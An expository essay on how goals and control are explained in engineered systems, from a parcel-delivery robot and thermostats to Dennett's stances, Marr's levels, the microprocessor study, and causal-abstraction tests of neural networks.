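# Explaining goals and control in artificial systems built from known parts

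## Goals, control and levels of description

Philosophers of science, cognitive scientists and artificial intelligence researchers all study how to explain goals and control in machines whose makers know the parts. These machines include thermostats, chess programs, robots, and agents built around language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text). An engineer can write down what each part does and how the parts connect. People who use, repair or regulate the machines usually describe them differently. They say that a robot is trying to get somewhere, that a chess program wants to protect its queen, or that one module is in charge. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what such descriptions add to the engineer's account and what evidence would justify them.

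A *component-level description* lists a system's parts, what each part does with its inputs, and how the parts connect. A *higher-level account* describes the whole system in terms such as function, goal, belief or control, without naming its parts.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a university uses a small wheeled robot, simpler than a real one would be, to carry parcels between its buildings. The robot has four main parts. A camera module turns images into a list of obstacles and marks a path as blocked on the map when an obstacle lies across it. The map is a table that lists each path's length and whether it is open or blocked. A route planner takes the map, the robot's position and a stored destination, and outputs the shortest open route as a list of points. It recalculates the route whenever the map changes. A motor controller takes the next point on the list and adjusts the current to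 the wheels until the measured speed and heading are right. If the camera module detects something within a metre, it sends a stop signal directly to the motor controller, overriding the route. A dispatcher in an office can radio the robot a new destination or a command to halt.

That is a component-level description. It includes the robot's *architecture*, the arrangement of its components and the rules for how they pass signals and take turns.

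One afternoon the robot sets out for door 12 with a parcel, covers half the distance, stops, turns round and drives back the way it came. With a log of the signals, an engineer can trace the whole episode. The camera module marked a path as blocked, the planner computed a new route, the new route began with the stretch just covered, and the motor controller swung the robot about. Somebody who watched from a window might still ask:

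- Why did it turn back? Was it looking for another way to door 12, or had it dropped the delivery?
- Who, or what, decided that it should?
- Was turning back a mistake?
- Would a robot with a different planner have done the same?

Looking up the stored destination answers most of the question about door 12. It is harder to say whether the turn was a mistake, because the log doesn't record what the robot should have done. It is also hard to say who decided, mainly because that question combines several different ones.

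### Three things called its goal

The university bought the robot so that parcels would reach the people who ordered them, undamaged and on the same day. This is the *designer's purpose*, which is what the makers or users want the system to do. It exists in contracts and in people's heads, and may not be represented anywhere in the robot.

The destination record, which holds the position of door 12, is a *represented goal*, meaning a goal stored in the system as a value, a sentence or a data structure that its other parts read. A copy of the university's delivery policy on the robot's memory card would not be a represented goal if no part ever opened the file.

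An *attributed goal* is one that an observer ascribes to a system because it explains or predicts the system's behaviour. For example, a student who has watched the robot all week as it went around puddles and parked bicycles and reached the same door each time says that it is trying to reach that door.

The designer's purpose, the goal represented in the robot and the goal an onlooker attributes to it usually coincide, so one word can cover all three. But if a clerk enters door 21 instead of door 12, the represented goal is door 21, and the student will soon attribute that goal to the robot, while the designer's purpose is still for the parcel to reach the person behind door 12. If the camera module mistakes deep shadow for an obstacle, the robot will keep to sunlit paths. A student who supposes that it is trying to stay in the light will predict its routes rather well, although nobody wanted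 this and no record in the robot concerns light. If the motor cable is cut, the destination record stays the same, but the robot stands still and gives an onlooker no reason to attribute a goal to it. The robot may also have no record of some parts of the designer's purpose. For example, the university would like the robot not to frighten dogs, but none of its parts has anything to do with dogs.

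### Three things called control

When the robot climbs a ramp, its wheels slow down and the motor controller raises the current until they return to the set speed. This is *regulation*, control in the sense of keeping a variable near a value despite disturbances. The rule that a stop signal overrides the route is an example of *coordination*, control in the sense of determining which component acts and when. No single component has to do the coordinating. In this robot, it depends partly on the wiring and partly on an order of priority that a programmer chose. The dispatcher has *authority*, control in the sense of the ability to direct, change or stop the system. Having this ability doesn't require having the right to use it, so a passer-by who picks up the robot also has a little authority.

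Any of these can fail while the others continue. If the radio link drops in an underpass, the dispatcher loses her authority over the robot, but it still holds its speed and stops for pedestrians. Even when the link works, she regulates nothing, because radio commands arrive too slowly to steady a wheel. A worn speed sensor disrupts regulation and makes the robot lurch, but the stop signal still overrides the route.

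So the question of who decided that the robot should turn back has several true answers. The motor controller carried out the turn. The planner's latest output controlled the wheels because of the rule that a new route replaces the old one. The dispatcher could have cancelled the turn but did not. An engineer who wants to change the behaviour needs to know about the rule, while a manager who wants to know who is responsible for a late parcel needs to know about the dispatcher.

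### Stances and levels of analysis

The student and the engineer also predict the robot's behavior differently. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies of prediction, which he called stances, with a chess-playing computer as his example.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what an object will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could predict the chess computer's printed move from the pressed key this way, though Dennett thought the work would be pointless. In practice, people take the physical stance when something breaks, and they can't predict a malfunction from any other stance unless somebody designed it in. A mechanic who knows that a cold battery delivers less current can predict that the robot will stall on the ramp in January.

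Someone who takes the *design stance* predicts a system's behavior by assuming that it works as designed, with each functional part doing its job. The parts may be large or small. In a chess computer, they might be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. The robot's component-level description already belongs to this stance. The statement that the planner outputs the shortest open route describes the planner's function, and a loose connection would make it false. A list of parts like this therefore already describes purposes as well as physics.

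From the *intentional stance*, one treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what is most rational given its goals, constraints and information. The robot's goal is to reach door 12, it cannot climb stairs, and it has information that the north path is blocked, so it should turn back and go round by the south. The student can work this out without knowing that the robot has a route planner, but must assume that the robot is well designed. Intentional predictions fail when a part breaks, as design-stance predictions do, but also when every part works and the design is poor.

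Ascriptions of belief and desire also depend on each other. A robot that drives to door 21 may have door 21 as its goal and a correct map, or door 12 as its goal and a map with the two numbers swapped. Dennett accepted this circularity and, for living creatures, anchored the ascriptions in their evident needs, the regularities of their behaviour and the assumption of good design. With a machine, one can also look inside, or swap the door numbers back and see where it goes.

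Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. The computer's opponent does best with the intentional stance, someone redesigning it with the design stance, and a repairman with the physical stance, and the same person can switch between them without contradiction. His definition does not require that the computer really have beliefs, and whether it does is still disputed. The definition also allows a distinction between two claims, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for readers of the forum LessWrong, draws from Dennett's later chapter "True Believers". The first is that a description in terms of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in a system's behaviour. The second is that a structure of roughly the same shape inside the system produces that pattern. A person can accept the first and doubt the second. Both hold for the robot on its way to door 12, because its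 destination record steers the wheels, but only the first holds for the robot that keeps to the sun.

The neuroscientist David Marr asked what a person must know to understand a machine that processes information. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) proposed three levels at which to understand such a machine and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

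The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. The register adds. It adds, and does not multiply, because of what shoppers expect of a bill:

- buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone;
- the order of the goods makes no difference;
- paying for two piles separately comes to the same total;
- an item bought and returned costs nothing overall.

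These four conditions do not quite define addition, although Marr claimed that they do. Taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the prices would also satisfy all four, but two items at £1 each would then cost about £1.26. The argument therefore needs a further premise, such as that two of an item cost twice as much as one. With that correction, the explanation still derives what the device should compute from the demands of the task.

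The middle level is the procedure, which consists of a representation for the inputs and outputs, here ordinary decimal numerals, and an algorithm, here adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The choice of representation affects what is easy to do. For example, it is easy to recognise a power of ten in decimal and a power of two in binary. The bottom level is the hardware. A register full of transistors may follow the same algorithm as a child with a pencil, and two engineers used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays noughts and crosses.

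The levels constrain each other only loosely. The robot's planner computes the shortest open route, because a blocked route is useless and a long one wastes the battery. It could search outwards from the robot's position or look up the route in a table prepared for every combination of closures, and either procedure could run on many kinds of chip. Marr thought the top level mattered most and that researchers neglected it. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, because the shape of a feather makes sense only once one understands aerodynamics.

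Marr's levels and Dennett's stances divide descriptions differently. A prediction based on transistors and switches belongs to the design stance as long as it assumes that they work, while Marr would count the transistors as hardware. Marr's phrase "the goal of the computation" does not imply that the system represents that goal. A cash register stores prices and totals, but it contains no statement that bills should be fair.

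### Levels are not parts

The planner is a part of the robot, while "It is delivering a parcel" is another description of the whole robot. The word "level" obscures this difference because people speak of both lower-level parts and lower-level descriptions. In *Levels*, the philosopher Carl Craver (2015) recommends asking anyone who talks about levels which items they are sorting, what relation puts one above another, and what places two at the same level.

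When applied to Marr's scheme, these questions show that the items at its levels are descriptions. Craver argues that theories of the computation, the algorithm and the hardware all apply to the same whole system in its working context. The algorithm is not part of the computation in the way that the planner is part of the robot. What a device computes also depends on its working context. The logarithm of a quotient is the difference of two logarithms, so a device that subtracts will carry out division, without any internal change, if its inputs and outputs stand for logarithms. Similarly, the robot's planner would find the cheapest connection for a call if it were given a table of telephone lines and their prices.

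One part can act on another, as when the planner's output changes what the motor controller does. A delivery does not act on the wheels in this way, because it consists of the wheels turning with a parcel on board and a recipient waiting. Craver makes the same point about the heart, whose beat consists of the movements of its chambers and is not a further effect of them.

Levels of control are a different kind of level. Craver's *Levels of mechanisms* gives the examples of bosses and employees, or sheriffs and deputies, who are distinct individuals, one of whom directs the other. The dispatcher is above the robot in this sense. Engineers often call a route planner the high-level controller because of its place in the chain of command. The planner is still a part, and even a full account of it is a component-level description.

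What counts as a working part depends on which activity of the whole one wants to explain, a point Craver takes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. If one is explaining how the robot delivers parcels, the latch on the parcel bay is a working part and the yellow paint is not, but the paint becomes one if one is explaining how the robot stays safe in traffic at dusk. Drawing up the list of four parts therefore required first deciding what the robot does.

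### How the two accounts may be related

A component-level description and a higher-level account need not compete. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in their *Introduction* to the collection *Levels of Explanation*, give the example of a bushfire. Lightning and a discarded match are rival explanations, since it is very unlikely that both started the same fire. Lightning and climate change are compatible explanations, one at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate. Robertson and Wilson find the notion of a level helpful here, but they cite Eronen's argument that the simpler notions of scale and composition can replace it. Even if the two accounts of a machine are compatible, there is still the question of what the higher-level one contributes, to which there are three possible answers.

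A description of a system's goals may *reduce* to the description of its parts. In that case, each term in the goal description corresponds to some state of the parts, and anyone with the full parts description and enough patience could derive the goal description from it. The standard example is the temperature of a liquid, which is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Likewise, "It is heading for door 12" would mean that the destination record holds door 12 and that the planner's output is driving the wheels, so removing the sentence from a full account of the parts would lose no facts.

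A statement about a system's goal may be a *useful summary*. "It keeps to the sun" doesn't correspond to a state of any part, and it is sometimes false because the camera module ignores faint shadows. People would still use the sentence because it is short and mostly right, and deriving the same predictions from the camera module's software might take a week.

A higher-level description may also *carry information that the parts description lacks*. On the day of the typing error, the robot went to the wrong door, but nobody could discover this by inspecting its parts, because which door was right depends on an order form in an office. The parts description can also leave out what would have happened with other parts. A robot whose planner used the prepared table would have turned back at the same spot, but an engineer who has traced the search steps of one planner does not yet know that.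 Robertson and Wilson report that philosophers who think higher-level explanations can be the better ones describe them as more proportionate, deeper or more abstract, and cases like this give their view some support.

A defender of reduction can answer both examples. If the component-level description includes the clerk, the order form and the recipient, "the wrong door" may become derivable from it, though somebody must still say whose wishes make a door the wrong one. Full descriptions of both planners together imply that either would have turned the robot back. Whether a higher-level account adds anything therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and on whether the question is about this robot or about any robot that would do the same job. The answer can also vary from sentence to sentence. "It is heading for door 12" may reduce to the robot's parts even if "it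 went to the wrong door" does not.

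## A microprocessor with every transistor mapped

The delivery robot has only four parts, so an engineer can keep a full description of them in mind. The MOS 6502, a microprocessor from 1975, has thousands of parts, mostly transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A microprocessor is a chip that carries out a program's instructions one after another. The 6502 and its near-twin, the 6507, ran the Apple I computer and the Atari video game console. Engineers understand these chips completely, and enthusiasts have mapped their wiring. The chips are therefore a good test of how much someone can learn from a full description of the parts alone, because the answers can be checked against textbooks.

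Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out that test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the chip with the methods neuroscientists use on brains, and asked whether the results would lead to the explanation that electrical engineering students learn. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio.

### The simulated chip

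A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and turned the pictures into a list of 3,510 transistors and their connections. The photographs did not show a layer with 1,018 more transistors, which only hold wires at a high voltage by default, so the group inferred those from the rest of the circuit. A simulator based on the list calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

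Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip for ten simulated seconds each. The games stood in for the behaviours of a laboratory animal. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls, so the recordings cover only the chip starting up each game.

### What the brain methods found

The first analysis used the chip's wiring diagram. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region by their patterns of connection. It found a group that stores information from one clock cycle to the next, two groups that mostly invert signals, and a group that controls signals on a shared set of wires. These groups are real, but they reflect positions in the circuit, since the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Nothing about them indicates that the chip adds numbers or follows instructions.

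Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording next applied this method to the microprocessor. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
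| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one too many, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The 186 transistors in the last row are easily mistaken for parts specific to one game. A transistor does the same job in every game, even if Donkey Kong is the only one of the three that fails when it is stuck on. It may, for example, belong to a circuit that adds binary digits. Suppose the fault spoils the carry from one column to the next, and only Donkey Kong's opening instructions include a sum that needs this carry. Then only Donkey Kong will fail, but a fourth game might fail too, and a slightly different version of Donkey Kong might not. The experiment supports the claim that this game will not start with this transistor stuck on, but it does not show what the transistor contributes when the game runs.

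Brown (2014) imagined a similar case in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that the ones with display problems all have damaged video cards. She learns that the video card is necessary for the display, but she still does not know how the computer works.

Tuning curves were no more helpful. A neuroscientist makes one by plotting how often a neuron fires against some feature of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a firing, and plotted how often it switched against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting the brightness. Their activity probably reflected differences between stages of the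 game.

In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs had almost no correlation, but a model with independent transistors failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Brain recordings have the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but in the chip it comes from very simple interactions. Average activity in different regions of the chip also had rhythms like those of brain tissue, although these were by-products of the computation.

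Another method infers that one signal influences another if the first signal's past helps to predict the second. It correctly found that the registers, which each store one byte, influence the accumulator, the register that receives the results of arithmetic. It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers while the chip ran Pitfall.

Dimension reduction came closest to the textbook description of the chip. Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals that could be mixed to approximate the original, and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the switch between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but Jonas and Kording could recognise the clock only because it was already on their list of known signals.

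### What an engineer knows

An engineer explains the chip by describing the cycle it repeats. The chip fetches a byte from memory, and a circuit called the decoder turns that byte into signals that switch other circuits on or off. If the byte is 105, for example, the chip adds the next byte in memory, plus any carry from an earlier sum, to the accumulator. The complete table of these codes is the chip's instruction set. The two phases of the clock keep the circuits in step, so one does not change a register while another is still reading it. The engineer also knows each module's name, its location on the silicon, and how its outputs depend on its inputs.

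Some of this knowledge could be derived, with patience, from the parts description. The decoder's wiring determines what byte 105 does, so one could work out the instruction set from the list of transistors. But the program isn't in that list, because Donkey Kong is a sequence of bytes in a cartridge, and the chip has the same transistors and wiring when it runs Pitfall. To explain why barrels roll down the screen, one has to include the cartridge in the system. The recordings do capture the program's bytes as they travel along the wires, but the voltages aren't labeled as instructions or numbers.

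People can simulate a system perfectly without understanding it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) makes this point with artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. Researchers can simulate every unit of such a network but would readily admit that they don't understand it.

### Functional analysis

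The philosopher Robert Cummins described the engineer's kind of explanation in his 1975 article "Functional Analysis". One explains a capacity of the whole system by simpler capacities that produce it when suitably organised. One can analyse those in the same way, until the remaining capacities are simple enough for physics to explain.

For example, the chip adds two bytes with a row of eight one-bit adders. Each takes one binary digit from each number, plus a carry from its neighbour, and outputs one digit and a new carry. Only the whole row can add numbers such as 100 and 27. Each adder consists of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, whose output is low only when both of its inputs are high. In a NAND gate, two transistors in series between the output and ground pull the output low when both are on. Otherwise the output stays high. The functional analysis ends at the transistor, because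 explaining why it switches requires the physics of silicon.

A functional analysis requires more than a list of parts and their connections. The list includes all 3,510 transistors on equal terms, while an analysis of adding leaves most of them out, groups the rest, and states what each group contributes. Like Marr's algorithms, the analysis can also stay true when the parts change, since eight one-bit adders made of relays would add two bytes in the same way. Capacities also don't match parts one to one. The same adder can update a player's score and calculate a memory address, so damage to it can have unrelated effects.

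A common objection to Cummins's account is that it counts too many things as functions. The chip also has a capacity to warm the air, which can be analysed into the transistors' capacities to give off heat, so giving off heat would be one of their functions. Cummins answers that an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind, and when their organisation is complex. The chip's heat is just the sum of its transistors' heat, however they are arranged, so this analysis explains very little. The answer seems right as far as it goes, but it does not bring in the designer's purpose. On Cummins's account, a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity that somebody wants to explain, whatever the designers intended.

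### Objections to the study

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some neuroscientists who heard Jonas present the work at a workshop thought he was attacking a straw man. The Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, acknowledged in its account of the study that Jonas and Kording had not tried every existing method. Jonas and Kording reply that they used standard techniques that graduate students learn. They also suggest improvements. An experimenter could make the chip repeat a single operation, so that the effect of removing a transistor would be easier to interpret. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could look for one. Better algorithms could search for a hierarchy of modules.

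These concessions narrow the result considerably. Applying this set of methods to complete data did not produce the engineer's explanation, but a different set might. Still, making the chip repeat an addition or searching it for an adder requires a guess about what the chip does, and that guess does not come from the parts data.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected that a chip is too different from a brain. Brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502. A processor can run any number of programs, but Sejnowski told Science News that in the brain "the software is the hardware".

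Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse than a brain. It is deterministic and much smaller, it has one type of transistor, and an experimenter can measure or change anything in it. This answers the points about variability and spare circuits well, but it answers the point about software poorly. Because a processor can run any program, its transistors have less specialised jobs than many neurons do, so removing a transistor is less informative. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip. Their study is therefore weaker evidence about brains than about machines, and Sejnowski's objection need not concern an engineer who wants to explain a computer.

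*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes artificial neural networks as the next test of neuroscience methods. As with the microprocessor, researchers can measure everything, but they have no textbook explanation to check their results against. They would have to judge a method by whether further experiments confirmed the understanding it gave them. To do that, they need to know what an experiment must show before a higher-level account counts as true of the parts.

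### When two levels match

The theory of causal abstraction gives an exact condition. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set it out for neural networks. They compare two causal models of the same system. The low-level model has a variable for each small part, and the high-level model has a few variables such as "running total". A mapping called τ (tau) translates low-level states into high-level states. Another mapping, ω (omega), translates interventions, which are changes that an experimenter forces on the variables. The high-level model is correct under these mappings if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

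τ(outcome of the low-level model under *i*) = outcome of the high-level model under ω(*i*).

Intervening on the parts and then translating the outcome into high-level terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then applying it to the high-level model.

One of their examples is a computer's hardware and the instructions it carries out. An experimenter could set the bits of the 6502's accumulator to 00000101, let the chip carry out an instruction to add 3 with no carry left over from earlier, and read the resulting bits, 00001000, as the number 8. Or she could read the starting bits as 5 and add 3 herself to get 8. If the two methods agree for every number and every instruction, the description in terms of numbers and instructions is true of the chip.

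The mapping ω does not have to cover every possible intervention. For example, forcing a transistor in the decoder to stay on changes what the instructions do, which does not correspond to changing a number in a register. Many of the removals on the chip were of this kind, which helps explain why their results were so hard to turn into statements about the program.

### Two circuits that add three numbers

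In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use a network that adds three numbers to explain how to test for such a match. Two simple circuits illustrate the test. Both add the numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Circuit P first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, while circuit Q first computes *b* + *c* and then adds *a*. Their outputs agree for every input, so nobody could tell the circuits apart by comparing outputs alone.

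The experimenter runs each circuit on the numbers 4, 5 and 7, and records the signal in the middle of the circuit. She then runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the middle signal with the one she recorded.

| | Circuit P | Circuit Q |
|---|---|---|
| Output for (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Output for (4, 5, 7) | 16 | 16 |
| Middle value for (4, 5, 7) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

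This procedure is called an *interchange intervention*. A high-level model that first adds *a* and *b* predicts 12, so it fits circuit P but not circuit Q.

A badly chosen swap can fail to distinguish circuits P and Q. If the recorded numbers are *a*′, *b*′ and *c*′, circuit P outputs *a*′ + *b*′ + *c* after the swap, and circuit Q outputs *a* + *b*′ + *c*′. These are equal whenever *a* and *c* change by the same amount. The 2021 paper illustrates its method with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), for which both circuits would output 12. The method requires the model's prediction to be right for all pairs, not just one.

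The experimenter copies the signal without reading it, so she does not need to know how the circuit encodes the middle value. The swap also reveals information that a circuit contains but does not use. Suppose circuit P had an extra wire carrying *b* + *c* to a warning lamp. Swapping the signal on that wire would leave the total at 6. Someone who only recorded signals would find *b* + *c* there and might conclude that the circuit uses it to compute the total, much as the tuning curves seemed to reveal transistors for brightness.

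Networks that learn from examples seldom match a simple model this well. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) reports swaps on GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it added three numbers between 1 and 10. It compares the results with models that add the first two numbers first, the last two first, or the outer two first. From layer 5 to layer 11, each model was right for only some of the swaps, and there was no clear point at which the network moved from one stage to the next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that, in practice, researchers who study large networks look for an approximate match. The usual measure is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts.

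### Mappings that fit anything

The signal to swap is obvious in circuits P and Q, but a neural network may spread one quantity across hundreds of units that also carry other quantities. Researchers therefore use a reversible mapping to convert the network's internal state into a new set of numbers, swap some of these, and convert the result back. They train the mapping until the swaps have the effects that their algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

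Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is empty. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs the task. The assumptions are:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer;
- at every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output;
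- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If an internal state still identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can calculate the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input and label the state with that value. After a swap, the mapping can convert the new labels into a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to provide enough distinct states.

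The theorem does not apply to circuit P. Once the circuit has added *a* and *b*, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same signals on its wires, so no mapping from those signals can recover *b* + *c*, which is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second. Large networks tend to keep enough information about their inputs for the second assumption to be roughly true.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, in some cases on networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their algorithm had a single variable, which recorded the order of the names. With non-linear mappings, the algorithm matched untrained language models with random weights with 100% accuracy, at every model size they tried. After full training, the match was less accurate for the smaller models, and only the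 larger models learned the task.

But these mappings failed on names that were not in their training data. A mapping that captured how the network represents the order of names should have worked on new names too. Testing on new cases therefore filters out some empty matches, although the theorem guarantees neither success nor failure on those cases.

Linear mappings gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not formally justify preferring linear mappings on that basis. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the network, so they too may supply part of the solution. There is also good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear mapping could miss those.

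They advise deciding case by case. Researchers who have independent reasons to think that a network encodes a feature linearly can restrict themselves to linear mappings. Others have to report how accuracy changes as the mapping becomes more complex, and so does anyone who tries to read a plan from a language model's internal states. The 6502 doesn't raise this problem, because its designers fixed the mapping before the chip existed. A high voltage is a 1, a low voltage is a 0, and eight bits in a register make a number. When a network has learned its own code, the mapping is a hypothesis that needs separate evidence.

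## Thermostats and the homeostat: goals in feedback devices

A heating system with a thermostat has few parts and no unknown code, so anyone can learn how it works in a few minutes. People still disagree about whether it has a goal and, if so, which of several numbers is the goal.

### How feedback works

A thermostat regulates a room's temperature in three steps. A sensor measures the temperature. The thermostat subtracts this reading from the *set point*, the temperature on the dial, to get the *error*. A heater then changes the room's temperature to reduce the error. The sensor measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this *negative feedback* because the correction has the opposite sign to the deviation from the set point.

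Most household thermostats only switch a heater on or off, but one that adjusts the heat smoothly is easier to calculate with. Let *x*(*t*) be the room's temperature in degrees Celsius at step *t*, with the dial at 20:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + 0.1(outdoor − *x*(*t*)) + 0.4(20 − *x*(*t*))

At each step, the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the outdoor temperature, and the device supplies heat equal to 0.4 times the error. (Above 20 degrees it cools the room instead.)

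Suppose it is 0 degrees outdoors and the room starts at 20. The error is zero, so the heater supplies nothing and the room drops to 18. At the next step the room loses 1.8 degrees and gains 0.8, which leaves it at 17. It then passes through 16.5 and 16.25 and settles at 16, where it loses 1.6 degrees per step and the heater supplies 1.6. The room can't stay at 20, because the heater supplies nothing at that temperature. If it is 10 degrees outdoors, the room settles at 18.

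A stronger correction helps only up to a point. If we replace 0.4 with a number *g*, the room settles at 20*g*/(0.1 + *g*) on a freezing day, so a *g* of 0.9 brings it to 18 degrees. But each step also multiplies the room's distance from its resting temperature by 0.9 − *g*. When *g* is 2, this factor is −1.1, so the room swings from too hot to too cold and back, and each swing is 10% larger than the last. The swings die out only if *g* is below 1.9, so no device of this kind can hold the room at even 19 degrees when it is freezing outside.

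Engineers remove the remaining error with an *integral term*, which depends on a running total of past errors:

*z*(*t*+1) = *z*(*t*) + (20 − *x*(*t*))

The heater now supplies an extra 0.1*z*(*t*) at each step. While the room is below 20, the total grows, and so does this extra heat. The total stops changing only when the room is at 20. Starting from 16 degrees on a freezing day, the room passes 20 after about ten steps, overshoots by less than 0.2 degrees, and then settles at 20. By then the total is also 20, so the integral term supplies 2 degrees per step, exactly what the room loses.

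### Which number is the goal?

Without the integral term, the dial reads 20 on a freezing day and the room stays at 16. The set point is a represented goal, since the comparison reads it. But on such a day the device's equation simplifies to

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + 0.5(16 − *x*(*t*)),

which also describes a thermostat set to 16 in a room that loses no heat. Someone who watched the thermometer only in freezing weather could attribute the goal of 16 degrees to the device and predict every reading. The prediction would fail on the first mild day.

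The temperature the tenant wants may differ from the one on the dial. To keep the room at 20 degrees on a freezing day, she must set the dial to 25. The represented goal is then 25, although the room is at the temperature she wants. If it warms to 10 degrees outside, the room will rise to 22, and she will have to turn the dial again.

A device can also behave this way without storing a set point. The expression 0.4(20 − *x*) equals 8 − 0.4*x*, so a heater that supplies 8 degrees per step, less 0.4 for each degree of room temperature, would do the same job, though no part of it would compare the temperature with 20.

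### Defining purpose by behaviour

Many scientists in the 1940s distrusted explanations by purpose because they seemed to require a future goal to cause earlier events. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to rescue the concept of purpose by defining it in terms of behaviour. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

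"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event.

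A torpedo that homes in on its target satisfies this definition. A clock does not, because its hands do not move towards any final condition, even though its makers had a purpose. Nor does a gun, which can serve somebody's purpose but can equally well be fired at random.

Rosenblueth and colleagues called purposeful behaviour *teleological* when the remaining error controls it, as in negative feedback. This definition removes the puzzle of how a future goal can guide present behaviour, since the torpedo's rudder responds to the present error. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct. They also compared badly damped feedback, like the thermostat with a *g* of 2, to the effects of an injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When a patient with this injury lifts a glass of water, the patient swings it in ever wider arcs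 and spills it. Wiener later called this "purpose tremor", and *The Things We Do* points out that the index of his book *Cybernetics* lists purpose only under that name.

The thermostat seems to count as purposeful under Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition, but the phrase "may be interpreted" makes that definition broad enough to include many other things. They conceded that it was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept of purpose useful enough to keep.

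The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions admit too much. Under them, even a still object "behaves" if other things move around it, because its relation to its surroundings changes. He also objected that a goal may not exist. Someone can search for treasure that was never buried, in which case there is no object for the searcher to reach a correlation with. Finally, he doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without implicitly relying on human purposes.

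Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they had written. They complained that he had offered no account of purpose himself, which they thought weakened his criticisms. Taylor accepted the complaint but denied that it weakened his criticisms. He then explained purpose in terms of an agent's desires and beliefs.

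The objection about missing goals has a better answer, at least for machines. A torpedo steers to bring a signal in its guidance circuit to zero, and that signal exists even if the torpedo is chasing an echo. But this answer depends on the torpedo's internal structure, which the 1943 essay had deliberately set aside.

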